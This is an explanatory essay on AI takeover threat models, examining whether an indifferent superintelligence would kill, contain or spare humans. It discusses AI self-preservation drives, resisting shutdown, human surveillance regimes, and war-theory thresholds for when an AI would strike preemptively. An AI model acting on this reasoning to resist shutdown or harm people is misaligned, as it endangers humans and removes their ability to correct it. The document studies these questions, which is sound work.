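# Could an impenetrable defence let a superintelligence leave humans alone?

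## Would an indifferent superintelligence need to remove humans?

A superintelligence is an agent far more capable than humans at nearly every cognitive task. AI risk researchers have long asked whether such an agent would kill people, and by September 2026 news outlets were explaining the question to general readers, as in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Much of the argument concerns an indifferent superintelligence, meaning one that does not care whether humans survive. Indifference alone would not keep humans safe. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) points out that hunters wiped out the sea mink, though none of them had set out to exterminate it.

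An indifferent superintelligence might kill people in self-defence, because humans could threaten it, above all by building a rival superintelligence with opposing aims. Some writers reply that a sufficiently advanced agent could secure itself with so few resources that it would not need to do anything about humans. This reply combines several claims, about the resources required, timing, physics and motive, and any of them could be false even if the others are true.

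### Why almost any goal brings self-protection

The standard account of why an AI would defend itself comes from *The basic AI drives* (2008), by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. His example, in the published transcript *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a chess-playing robot that chooses whichever actions best serve its goal. The robot can't play chess if someone unplugs it, so it rates any action that lets this happen as very bad and will work to prevent it, even though nobody programmed it to fear death. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal, because an agent that no longer exists can't pursue it. Omohundro also argues that an agent has reason to guard its goal as well as its hardware, because if someone rewrites the goal, the agent will spend its whole future on what it now regards as the wrong thing.

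Omohundro calls these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Careful designers might counteract them, and a few unusual goals never produce them. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of two AIs with the same goal, where the weaker might destroy itself to leave the stronger in charge.

The drive for self-preservation does not determine how a superintelligence would protect itself. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) repeats the point that switching a superintelligence off would thwart almost any aim it had, and then says it could avoid this by spreading copies of itself through the internet or talking people into leaving it plugged in. Neither requires killing anyone. The claim that it would kill to protect itself needs a further argument that killing is the best protection available.

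### The rival argument

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that even an indifferent superintelligence would have a reason to remove humans, because they could build another superintelligence if nothing stopped them. Unaided humans may stand no chance against the first superintelligence, but a second could be a real problem for it. To leave people alive, the first would have to either build all its infrastructure to withstand whatever they made next or watch them closely enough to stop them making it. Soares thinks taking people apart for raw material is probably easier than building such defences and much easier than monitoring people who would be trying to subvert the monitoring.

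The comparison is plausible, but Soares gives no figures for it, and killing everyone may be harder than he supposes. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, writing in Scientific American, describes a study of whether an AI could exterminate humanity with nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change. His team concluded that it would be very hard, but not impossible. The study leaves out any weapons a superintelligence might invent, which weakens it as evidence against Soares.

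A better objection is that an agent worried only about rivals does not need to kill anyone. It needs to end the human capacity to build advanced AI, and a commenter under Soares's post pointed out that seizing the computer chips would do much to achieve that. Another commenter proposed destroying all human technology, then conceded that this might be just as bad for most people, since billions depend on global supply chains to stay alive.

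One commenter doubted that a rival would be dangerous at all, because an established superintelligence would be far better than humans at building the next generation of AI, and unaided humans would never catch up. The rival argument would then apply only during the transition, before the first machine's dominance is complete. If that is right, the danger to people from this motive peaks early and then fades. Soares's argument requires only that the rival be a threat "in principle", but an agent with a long enough lead might reasonably give such a threat very little weight.

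Comparisons with animals give less support than intended to the idea that a superintelligence would leave humans alone, because they omit Soares's worry that humans could build something able to overthrow it. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do* observes that humans could eradicate bees, which are sometimes dangerous, but have no incentive to try. However, bees have never shown any sign of building something that could overthrow beekeepers.

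### The shield reply

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, stated the reply explicitly in a comment beneath the post. Christiano wrote that killing most humans might be the easiest way for a weak AI to prevail in a conflict, but that the threat to a very powerful AI would be negligible. Even a moderately advanced civilisation, he argued, could make itself almost entirely safe from humans using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Such a civilisation would have a shield, meaning any arrangement, material or not, that protects an agent from attack while leaving the possible attacker alive. Examples include walls and backup copies.

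Christiano did not conclude that people are safe. He put the chance that an AI takeover involves billions of deaths nearer 50% than 99%. To get from cheap security to human survival takes five premises:

1. Security is attainable. A superintelligence can build a shield that holds against humans and against anything they build.
2. Security is cheap. Shielding itself costs the agent less than removing people would.
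3. The shield is ready in time, before humans can do serious damage or produce a rival.
4. The shield lasts. It goes on holding as human technology improves.
5. No other motive for killing people remains.

Soares and Christiano seem to disagree about the second premise, and strictly speaking they need not. Christiano's figure is an absolute price. Soares is making a comparison, and a truly indifferent agent has reason to attend only to the comparison. Write *S* for the cost of the shield and *p* for the residual risk, which is the chance of a successful attack that remains after a defence is in place. Write *R* for the cost of removing people, including the danger of a botched attempt, and *r* for the risk that remains once they are gone. Let *V* be everything the agent stands to lose. On grounds of security alone, it leaves people alive only if

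*S* + *pV* < *R* + *rV*.

An indifferent superintelligence would give no weight to human lives when choosing between shielding itself from humans and removing them. Even if a shield used only a trillionth of all resources, the superintelligence would prefer removal if that used half a trillionth and left no more risk.

Two things could still lead the agent to leave humans alone. It may need a shield anyway, against accidents, other AIs or civilisations elsewhere, in which case *S*, counted as the extra resources needed to leave humans alive, falls close to zero. Or the agent may not be perfectly indifferent. Christiano relied mainly on this possibility, arguing that sparing humans would take so few resources that even a tiny preference for or against their survival would matter more. Soares answered that he had explicitly been discussing only an AI that does not care at all. The two positions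 are compatible, because a shield that takes few resources makes it easier to spare people, but the agent still needs some reason to do so.

### Shielding the AI or containing the humans

A shield around the AI itself has to withstand a rival superintelligence, which may be nearly the equal of the first and whose strength nobody can know in advance. This severe requirement is easy to overlook when the imagined attackers are people. In a popular Uproxx article, for instance, an AI that fears humans escapes into space, where people would find it hard to follow. Distance is a decent shield against people with rockets, but a rival superintelligence could go wherever the first one went.

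The agent could instead contain humans, watching and restricting them so that they cannot build a dangerous weapon or a rival AI. On any given day, containment is the easier task, because a superintelligence outclasses people by definition. One commenter under Soares's post imagined several superintelligent AI police for every person, which together would not use much energy compared with the person's own body. The police would be copies of machinery that the AI society already had everywhere, so the agent would have little new to develop. Live Science's *We're the best servants anyone could dream of* describes a milder version, in which humans willingly install the monitors themselves.

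If containment misses a single project, that project could produce a rival, and the AI would then need the shield around itself after all. The AI would also have to keep watching for as long as humans have the means to build a rival. Humans would survive under this permanent guard, but the AI would hardly be leaving them alone.

### Threat is one motive of four

Even a perfect defence would remove only one reason for an agent to harm people, which is that they threaten it. It might still harm them because it could use the matter and energy they are made of or depend on, because its industry wrecks their habitat, or because it dislikes them.

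Advocates of the extinction argument often treat self-preservation and resource acquisition as a single motive for removing humans. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how people argue about AI risk, found 14 chains of reasoning, from 12 speakers, that end with a misaligned superintelligence eliminating humanity. These chains include both motives in the same step. The reply that a superintelligence could shield itself instead addresses self-preservation but not resource acquisition.

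Soares's main argument is about resources, and he offers the rival only as an additional reason. He recalls, without having rechecked the sum, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times the energy that sunlight delivers to a square metre in a day. A commenter objected that the AI could burn this stock only once, since it built up over a long time. Another replied that the AI could burn it and then put solar panels in its place. An indifferent agent could also take the biosphere's energy as well as the sun's far greater supply, so long as harvesting the biosphere yields more energy than it uses. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, retells the argument as a parable in which the AI burns people for fuel and strips the sun of its hydrogen.

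An AI could kill humans as a side effect without having any interest in their bodies. If it enclosed the sun in a Dyson sphere, a vast structure of energy collectors, the Earth would freeze. Christiano thinks it more plausible that rapid industrialisation would ruin the climate first. An indifferent AI would, by definition, not kill humans out of dislike, but a real AI might not be indifferent. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt notes that humans are prominent in an AI's training and that it could pick up preferences about them there, though he thinks an active wish to kill them is unlikely.

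Greenblatt also estimated that, if misaligned AIs have taken over, there is a 15% chance that industrial expansion causes human extinction. If it does not, he gave about 5% to extinction through the takeover itself or the effort to hold on to power. He attributed perhaps 4% to an active wish to kill people. These are one researcher's guesses, from notes he described as low-effort, so the exact values are not reliable. But if they are even roughly right, the shield reply addresses a minor part of the danger. That part is less than the full 5%, because some of those deaths would come in the fight for power before any shield was up.

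The motives are also harder to separate in practice. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin objects to Greenblatt that humans would fight back, so industry is unlikely to kill them while they stand by. An agent whose factories were ruining the Earth would therefore make new enemies, and its shield would have to hold against them. Conflict among AIs also mixes the motives. Christiano thought the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover was that AIs at war with each other would seize resources from people in order to win. Security from humans would not prevent this, though security from other AIs might.

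A superintelligence may also have reasons to spare people. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that a misaligned AI would not necessarily cause a catastrophe, even with an enormous advantage in strength. One case it examines is a powerful AI that must compete with rivals for what humans produce. Such a reason would add to the cost of removal in the inequality above.

### How secure is secure enough?

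A defence is impenetrable if no physically possible attack could get through it. It is provably secure if a mathematical proof shows that it resists a stated class of attacks, given stated assumptions. The proof does not apply if an attack falls outside that class or an assumption is false. A defence is secure enough if the remaining risk is so low that removing people would not be worthwhile.

The shield reply needs only the last of these, so it is more defensible than the word "impenetrable" suggests. But the standard can still be demanding when the agent has a lot to lose. It is worth using up to a billionth of everything the agent has to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of losing it all, and removing humans might take far less than that.

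Security proofs and physical limits bear on whether a sufficient shield is attainable, and estimates of the resources required bear on whether it would take few of them. The third premise concerns the period before the shield is ready, when the agent may have reason to attack preventively, which means striking now because it expects the other side to be more dangerous later. Political scientists have modelled this situation between states.

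Whether the shield lasts depends on the offence-defence balance, which is the amount of resources an attacker needs to overcome each unit of resources a defender uses. Conditions are defence-dominant if defending takes far fewer resources than attacking, and offence-dominant in the reverse case. The balance matters most at technological maturity, the state in which a civilisation has developed every useful technology that physics allows. If defence dominates at that point, no later invention can defeat the shield. The claim that war in space favours defenders, if true, would support the fourth premise. Fortresses and computer security provide real cases of defences that held or failed, though with humans on both sides. None of this evidence can establish the fifth premise, because an agent that is perfectly safe from humans may still have a use for their sun.

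## Estimates of what defence, containment and elimination cost

The inequality in the previous section compared two ways of staying secure. It left out the resources that humans take up and any value the agent places on their survival. With those added, and with new meanings for the letters, a superintelligence tolerates humans if

*S* + *r* + *R* < *E* + *e* + *V*.

Each term is a share of all the resources the agent expects to control in the long run.

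- *S* is the cost of defence, including any containment of humans.
- *r* is the residual risk multiplied by the share of resources that a successful attack would destroy.
- *R* is what the agent forgoes by sparing people, such as sunlight, land and time.
- *E* is the cost of eliminating them.
- *e* is the expected loss from the risk that remains once they are gone.
- *V* is the value the agent places on human survival. It is zero for an indifferent agent and negative for one that would prefer people dead.

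A risk-neutral agent can add these up directly, because it considers a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything as bad as a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a millionth of what it has.

In a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed values for three of the terms. He put *R*, the extra resources an AI could get by killing humans, at between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. He thought a defence using much less than a trillionth of resources would leave much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble from humans. That puts *S* below 10⁻¹² and *r* below 10⁻⁹, with *r* lower still if serious trouble falls short of total loss. He did not derive any of these figures, and he gave none for *E* or *e*.

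The table applies the rule, assuming that elimination costs 10⁻¹⁰ in total, a number chosen only for illustration. The high figures are the upper limits of Christiano's guesses. The low figures use the bottom of his range for *R* and assume that *r* is equally small.

| Agent | *S* | *r* | *R* | *E* + *e* | *V* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent, high figures | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0 | Removes humans |
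| Indifferent, low figures | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0 | Tolerates humans |
| Slightly in favour of humans, high figures | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁸ | Tolerates humans |
| Slightly against humans, low figures | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹⁰ | −10⁻⁸ | Removes humans |

Christiano's guesses don't settle whether an AI indifferent to humans, the kind Soares was discussing, would leave them alone. It would remove them if his high figures are right and tolerate them if his low figures are right. A preference worth one part in a hundred million would be enough to settle the question either way.

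The cost of the defence itself, *S*, makes almost no difference. On the high figures, the residual risk *r* is a thousand times larger than *S*, so an agent that could halve *r* by spending a hundred times more on defence should do so. The claim that security is cheap holds only if *r* is small, and *r* is much harder to estimate than the cost of a wall or a guard.

### How much is a trillionth?

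The Sun puts out about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. A trillionth of that is 3.8 × 10¹⁴ watts, roughly twenty times what human civilisation uses today. At about 100 watts each, eight billion human bodies need 8 × 10¹¹ watts, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output, so a trillionth would meet that need nearly 500 times over.

An AI that controlled only the present world economy would need a much larger share of its resources to keep humans alive. A trillionth of humanity's current power use is about 20 watts, while human metabolism alone equals around 4% of current power use. Christiano's claim therefore holds only for an agent that has expanded well beyond Earth or expects to. An agent that expects to own a galaxy could use a few per cent of Earth's energy to guard people for a decade and lose almost nothing relative to what it expects to have, unless this slowed its expansion.

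### Watching people

The researcher Carl Shulman seems to have been the commenter who proposed several superintelligent AI police for every person, since a comment under Yudkowsky's essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) credits him with another remark from the same side of that exchange. He thought the police would take far less than a trillionth of the AI's resources. They could also run the human habitat and control its technical infrastructure, so some of those resources would go to upkeep that people needed anyway.

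The arithmetic supports him. Four guards per person, each using 20 watts like a human brain, would draw slightly less power than the person's own body. If each guard needed a kilowatt instead, guarding all of humanity would take about 3 × 10¹³ watts, which is less than a tenth of a trillionth of the Sun's output. Robot bodies and sensors would add to this, but the total could grow many times over and still be a tiny fraction of the Sun's output.

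Soares objected to monitoring because people would be working to subvert it. "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" he asked in a footnote to *But why would the AI kill us?*. Shulman's reply does not really meet this objection, which concerns the chance that somebody outwits the guards. That chance belongs in *r*, while the power the guards consume belongs in *S*. Shulman did call the machinery "impregnable", which would make *r* tiny, but whether an AI can build such machinery is what is in dispute.

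The guards would need to be extraordinarily reliable. If each of eight billion people is an independent risk, and the agent wants the yearly chance of any dangerous escape to stay below one in a billion, the chance per person has to be about 10⁻¹⁹ a year. Experience could never confirm such a rate, because even a million years without an escape would amount to only 8 × 10¹⁵ person-years, too few by a factor of at least a thousand. The agent would have to rely on its understanding of how the system works.

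The target is easier to reach than it looks, because anyone who slipped past a guard would still need chips, electricity and enough time to build a rival superintelligence, which would then have to defeat the existing one. Five independent hurdles that each stopped all but one attempt in ten thousand would reduce an attempt's chance of success to 10⁻²⁰. But the hurdles probably wouldn't be independent. If copies of one AI ran all of them, a flaw that let someone past the first might let them past the rest.

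Self-replicating industry makes surveillance even harder, because it can grow from a small seed that people might hide underground or on an asteroid, far from any guarded town. If a one-tonne seed doubled every month, it would grow to a trillion tonnes in 40 months. A surveillance lapse of a few years could therefore leave the agent facing an industry comparable to its own.

But the agent's own industry can also grow exponentially. If both double at the same rate, the hidden factory stays the same tiny fraction of the agent's economy. This protection ends once the agent has used up the resources within reach and stops growing, because a hidden factory can keep doubling. Large factories give off a lot of waste heat, though, which an agent watching the whole solar system should be able to see. The worst case is probably a seed that leaves for another star while still small.

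Killing everyone would solve only part of this problem, because it would prevent new seeds but not remove any already planted. A factory that had escaped surveillance could also escape an extermination campaign, and if an AI ran it, it could keep operating without its builders. Hidden industry therefore raises *e* as well as *r*.

### Sunlight

In his essay, Yudkowsky disputes the claim that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Seen from the Sun, Earth covers about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sky, so an AI that enclosed the Sun in a Dyson sphere and left a hole for Earth's light would give up that share of the Sun's energy. Yudkowsky compares this with asking Bernard Arnault, whose fortune was $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but his wealth gives him no reason to pay.

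This is correct for an indifferent agent. If the agent's resources are the Sun's output, sparing the sunlight sets *R* at 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, and something on the other side of the inequality has to outweigh that. Yudkowsky adds that an AI that wanted to keep people alive would not need a large solar system to do so, because human bodies run on 800 gigawatts, about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

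A hole in the sphere would not be quite enough to keep Earth habitable because, as a commenter pointed out, the sphere would have to radiate its waste heat as infrared, and some of that would fall on Earth. If the sphere lay inside Earth's orbit and radiated evenly in all directions, Earth would receive its usual sunlight through the hole and about the same amount of energy again as infrared, which would warm the planet by something like 50°C. The agent would have to aim its waste heat elsewhere or shade Earth from it, though the commenter thought this would take few extra resources.

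The agent might want the Sun's matter as well as its light. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years of Earth, and that mass-energy limits how much computing an agent can do. Leaving the Sun alone for Earth's sake would then mean giving up nearly all the matter nearby. However, the agent could take the Sun apart and light the Earth with lamps. Fusing hydrogen releases about 0.7% of its mass as energy, so keeping Earth as bright as it is now for ten billion years would use around 4 × 10⁻¹¹ of the Sun's mass. That is a smaller fraction than the share of sunlight in Yudkowsky's example.

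People could in principle trade with the AI for their sunlight, which would reduce *R*. Yudkowsky rejects this. The law of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but not that a people's labour is worth more than the land they live on. Yudkowsky doubts that humans could do more with $77 of sunlight than a superintelligence could, by the superintelligence's own standards. A commenter objected that workers routinely sell billionaires things worth far more than $77. That is true, but billionaires cannot yet make a better worker out of the same materials.

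### Delay

Christiano thought that the AI's sacrifice in sparing people should be measured in lost time, not lost sunlight. He expected industry to wreck the human habitat before any Dyson sphere did, so the AI would have to build more carefully to spare people, which would delay it. He guessed that the delay would be closer to a month than a year, or hours or days on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's own assumptions of much faster progress.

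Space is expanding, so galaxies more than about 16 billion light years away are already out of reach, even for a probe travelling at almost the speed of light. Each year of waiting brings that limit roughly one light year closer, which shrinks the reachable volume by about three parts in 16 billion, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. A month's delay therefore puts about 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹ of that volume out of reach, which is well within Christiano's range for *R*.

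Ryan Greenblatt reached a similar view in his notes for Redwood Research. He expected the delay to be under a month and very likely under a year, and put the loss at well below a billionth of the resources the AIs would eventually have. Of the ways to spare people, he thought preserving the Earth's environment would use the most resources, though still less than a billionth. Keeping people alive in shelters while the oceans boiled would use less, and scanning their brains and running them as software might use only a trillionth. An AI with a very weak preference for human survival might well choose one of the last two options, neither of which would leave humans alone.

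Whether an agent loses more by sparing Earth's sunlight or by accepting a month's delay depends on how far it can spread. A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay observed that the reachable universe offers perhaps 10²⁰ times the Sun's output. If an agent can colonise other galaxies and will use all of this, Earth's sunlight is about 10⁻³⁰ of the total and a month's delay loses far more, so Christiano is right about such an agent. Yudkowsky's figure is more relevant to an agent confined to the solar system. The Sun has about five billion years left, so a month's delay loses 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ of the total, and giving up Earth's sunlight for the whole period loses 27 times as much.

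These estimates assume an agent that is patient and has no competitors. Greenblatt notes that some AIs might care so much about the near future that they would lose more than one part in a million from a month's delay. An agent that valued each year 10% less than the one before would lose nearly 1% by waiting a month. He adds that such an agent would have less reason to seize power and be more willing to make deals with humans.

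An AI could lose much more by sparing humans if it were competing with other AIs. Suppose two equally matched AIs each double their industry every month. If one pauses for a month to protect the Earth, its share of their combined industry falls from a half to a third. A tiny preference for human survival can't justify that loss. This is why Christiano worried so much about war between AIs. Gaining a few days matters little to AI society as a whole, but it matters a great deal to the side that gains them. Soares replied that he did not expect long fights over resources, because he thought a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, an AI would lose less by sparing people than Christiano feared, because it would not be racing a rival.

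### What elimination would cost

Soares treats killing people as the easy option, and his critics have mostly answered that it might still not be worth the effort. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay compared killing people to an American invasion of Costa Rica, which would take the United States little effort but bring it even less benefit. The commenter said an AI would have to contend with people's resistance, the laws and norms that protect them, and the reputation it would earn among other agents, who might see it as violent and untrustworthy.

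Others in the discussion thought the cost of eliminating humans would be close to zero. In their scenario, an AI with advanced nanotechnology (machines built to atomic precision) could kill everyone before anyone knew they were under attack. They also argued that the benefits were larger than the comparison with Costa Rica suggested, because extra energy early on would let the AI send out more probes before distant galaxies moved out of reach.

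Human resistance probably becomes negligible as the AI's lead grows. If exterminating humans delayed its expansion by a day, the AI would lose about 5 × 10⁻¹³ on the estimate of delay above, far less than it would lose from the month's delay that keeping the Earth habitable might cause. Human law would also protect people less and less once they could no longer enforce it. But the harm from a bad reputation depends on how powerful the other AIs are, so a superintelligence with peers has a reason for restraint that a lone one would lack.

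An agent seeking security also has less reason to kill the last humans than to kill most of them. In the comments on his Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt asked whether killing 90% of people would improve an AI's odds of taking over more than killing 30%. The same question applies after a takeover. A few thousand survivors in remote places would be hard to find and could not build a chip factory, let alone a rival superintelligence. An agent concerned only with its own safety might kill many people but stop well short of extinction.

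### When every other term is tiny

On Christiano's figures, the terms other than *V* are all around a billionth or less, if eliminating humans takes as few resources as Soares thinks. Even a very slight preference about humans then decides what happens to them. Christiano thought this was the real crux of the disagreement. He pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and that people would happily spend much more than that on many causes, including the good treatment of fictional characters. He thought it implausible that anyone could be confident an AI would care less than this about the civilisation that created it.

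Yudkowsky replies, in effect, that an AI might care about a great many things. If Arnault gave away his fortune in random gifts of $77, he would run out after about two billion of them, and there are far more than two billion things he could spend $77 on. One commenter answered that Arnault has given roughly $100 million to charity, over a million times the sum in the example. Another thought humans were in a better position than someone begging for a gift, since they would only be asking to keep what they already had. The two comments make the comparison with Arnault less persuasive, but neither provides much evidence about an AI's motives.

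A more serious problem is that an agent with a slight preference for something need not spend even a slight share of its resources on it. A commenter on the Redwood Research notes gave the example of someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents. That person buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Similarly, if preserving the Earth requires giving up one galaxy out of a billion, an AI that likes the Earth a little may still prefer what it could do with the galaxy. In terms of the rule, a preference with a fixed absolute size becomes a smaller *V* as the agent's total resources grow.

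Another commenter took this reasoning to an extreme. At the physical limit, a kilogram of matter might perform about 10³⁵ operations a second. If a comfortable human life takes up 100 times the person's own weight, or about eight tonnes, that matter could instead perform about 10³⁹ operations every second, which the commenter equated with three billion years of work by every computer that exists today. Yet eight tonnes for each person alive adds up to only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ of the Sun's mass. An agent that allocates matter as a share of the total would hardly notice this amount, while one that considers what else it could do with the matter would find this use of it absurd.

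Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he meant a willingness to give up a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, however much that turned out to be. He thought such caring was fairly natural, because even people who lean towards utilitarianism probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. His critics answered that humans are a poor guide to AIs trained in other ways. Nobody in the exchange had evidence about how a superintelligence would weigh human lives against extra resources, and the outcome for humans could depend entirely on that.

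Greenblatt's probabilities are guesses, and they changed a good deal between the notes and the later comments. In the notes he gave about an 85% chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, whether from its own preferences or because other civilisations might reward it for doing so. He gave around a 70% chance that such a motive exists and is enough to prevent deaths from industrial expansion. In the comments he gave only about a 35% chance that AIs would care enough in their own right to spend more than one part in ten billion of their resources on human survival. He still thought that trade with other civilisations might well supply the motive if the AI's own preferences didn't.

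An agent may also fail to act on a preference this small. Greenblatt notes that people and organisations rarely get round to their easiest and least important priorities, and that an AI might be the same. Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay gave the example of AlphaGo, a program that played the board game Go and aimed to win by any margin. Near the end of a game it was sure to win, it would let a lead of 2.5 points shrink to half a point. A superintelligence with a similar attitude to resources would not calculate them to the ninth decimal place, so neither the sunlight nor a faint liking for humans would determine what it did.

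If a weak preference is enough to make an AI spare humans, a different weak preference could be enough to make it kill them. The same commenter who brought up peaches and apples suggested that an AI with weak motives concerning the Earth might want to make it beautiful, or to maximise the number of law-abiding inhabitants, in ways that killed everyone. Greenblatt considers a benign motive much more likely than a murderous one, mainly because he expects that an AI that wanted something about humans would, on reflection, settle on a less specific goal.

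### A risk that recurs every year

Christiano's one-in-a-billion figure has no period attached to it, and it makes a great difference whether it covers one year or the whole future. If the yearly risk is a constant 10⁻⁹, the chance that the defence holds for 10¹⁰ years is

(1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10¹⁰) ≈ e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.00005.

Over ten billion years, the defence fails with a probability of about 99.995%. If a failure destroys everything, and the agent would otherwise have gained the same value each year, it should expect to lose about nine-tenths of the value of the whole period, so *r* is about 0.9. Keeping the total risk over that period to one in a billion would require an average yearly risk of 10⁻¹⁹.

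A longer time horizon also favours elimination, because its cost occurs only once while the risk from leaving humans alone accumulates. At the table's illustrative cost of 10⁻¹⁰, a yearly risk of 10⁻⁹ adds up to more than the cost of removing humans in a little over five weeks. An indifferent agent that planned for the long run would act even sooner, unless it expected the risk to fall.

The yearly risk could well fall over time. If it began at 10⁻⁹ and halved every century, the total risk over all future time would be about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷. This is still more than a hundred times Christiano's limit, but far from certain failure. Once the agent had copies of itself around many stars, a successful attack in one place would also destroy only a small part of what it owned, unless every copy shared the same weakness. Only the part of the yearly risk that killing people would remove counts against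 sparing them, so the risks from accidents and other civilisations don't count.

The agent could also delay deciding whether to eliminate humans, since it can do so later but can't easily bring them back. If it was unsure how much it valued them, or suspected that another civilisation might one day reward it for keeping them safe, it would have reason to keep them alive as long as they posed almost no danger. It would compare its options again whenever human technology improved or its own defences changed.

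## Models of attack before the shield is ready

An agent that postpones its decision about humans has to survive in the meantime. The estimates in the previous section mostly describe a civilisation that already controls a star or a galaxy. A new superintelligence would more likely run on chips in data centres that humans own, guard and supply with electricity. The owners could cut the power or wipe the storage, and an army could bomb the buildings. A nearly perfect shield may be possible at technological maturity, but it wouldn't protect an AI that hasn't yet built the mines and factories needed to make it.

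Copies on other machines would make the AI harder to destroy, but at this stage they would still need human power stations and networks, and people who found them would have reason for alarm. The dangerous period lasts until the AI can defend itself without human help, which might take days or decades. Theories of war between states can help us work out who has reason to attack during this period.

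### Why a weakening side may attack

War destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so both should prefer a settlement that gives each at least what it could expect from fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that rational states may still fight because they can't commit to keeping a settlement. Suppose a state that is growing stronger would like to promise not to exploit its future strength. No higher authority can hold it to the promise, and once it is strong it will have reason to demand more. The other state can foresee this and may attack while it still has a good chance of winning. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

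It can lead to war even if each state knows the other's strength and aims perfectly. The weakening state doesn't have to expect an attack, either. Fearon stresses that it fears the peace it will have to accept once the other side is stronger.

Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large the change has to be. Let *p* be the rising side's chance of winning a war today, Δ the amount by which that chance is about to grow, and *d* the fraction of the stake that war destroys. Both sides care about the long run. If the weakening side fights now, it can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) of the stake. If it waits, it will have to concede as much as the rising side could then get by fighting, which is (*p* + Δ)(1 − *d*), and it can keep only the rest. Fighting now is better if

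Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*.

The weakening side attacks, in other words, if waiting would lose it more than a war would destroy.

### Humans as the weakening side

An AI building a shield is growing stronger relative to humans, so humans are the first to have a motive to strike early. Suppose the AI would win a war 60% of the time today and 99% of the time in a year, when its shield is ready, and that war destroys a tenth of the stake. Humans who fight now can expect 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 of the stake. If they wait, the AI will be able to get 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891 by fighting, so humans can keep at most 0.109 in peace. In Powell's model, humans therefore attack now. With the same odds, they would wait only if war destroyed more than 28% of the stake.

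In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this theory to AIs with roughly human-level power. He expects large power shifts because AI improves as developers add data and computing power, sometimes gains abilities suddenly, and may begin to improve itself. He worries most about sudden jumps, since gradual change leaves more room for bargaining.

The two sides might also fight because they disagree about who would win. A score on an AI benchmark can't be converted into a chance of victory, and there has never been a war between humans and AIs to learn from. Goldstein adds that people who think of AIs as docile tools may put their chance of winning at 100% and see no reason to bargain.

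A war might be hard to limit once it began. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities and civilians because each side has its own to protect. An AI may have neither, and its data centres may be in human cities. Goldstein excludes AIs that are vastly stronger than humans, because they would lose almost nothing by fighting. His analysis therefore applies to the period before the shield is ready, not after the AI is dominant.

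Splitting the change into smaller steps does not by itself remove the motive to attack. Suppose the shield went up in four equal stages over the year, each adding just under 10 percentage points to the AI's chance of winning. Humans who looked only one stage ahead would never attack, because they would lose slightly less in each stage than a war would destroy. They would end up with 0.109 of the stake, and the AI would have disarmed them without a war. Humans who foresaw all four stages would still attack at the start, because attacking then would be worth 0.36 to them and waiting only 0.109. A slower change could keep the peace if humans held enough of the stake in the meantime to make up for what they would lose at the end.

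### When the AI would strike first

As the rising side, the AI normally does better by waiting. Its own motive to strike early returns if it might not survive the wait, because humans could shut it down or build a rival superintelligence. Let *q* be the chance that one of these happens within the year, and count either as a total loss. With the same odds as before, and a flat cost of 0.1 for fighting now, a strike today is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 of the stake. Waiting is worth 0.99(1 − *q*). The AI gains by striking now only if

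0.99(1 − *q*) < 0.5,

which means that *q* has to exceed about 49%.

The threshold depends slightly on how the losses from war are counted. It is about 45% if war destroys a tenth of whatever the winner gets, as in Powell's model, and about 44% if the AI would also lose the flat 0.1 by fighting a year later.

The example also assumes that the AI knows the odds, cares only about its average result, and treats victory as the end of all danger. The AI must choose today between striking and waiting the whole year. If it could strike at any time, it would sometimes do better to wait a few weeks for its odds to improve and then strike.

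A 49% yearly danger would be surprising for an AI that people trust, but not for one they have caught deceiving them. If the owners have already scheduled a shutdown, *q* is close to 100%. Even then, a weak AI has little reason to fight. An AI with a 10% chance of winning gains nothing on average from a strike that uses up a tenth of what is at stake.

Fear of a human attack doesn't by itself justify striking first. If the AI would win 60% of the time whoever started the war, it could let humans start it and be no worse off. This no longer holds if surprise gives an advantage to whoever attacks first. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, so without a sheriff neither can trust the other.

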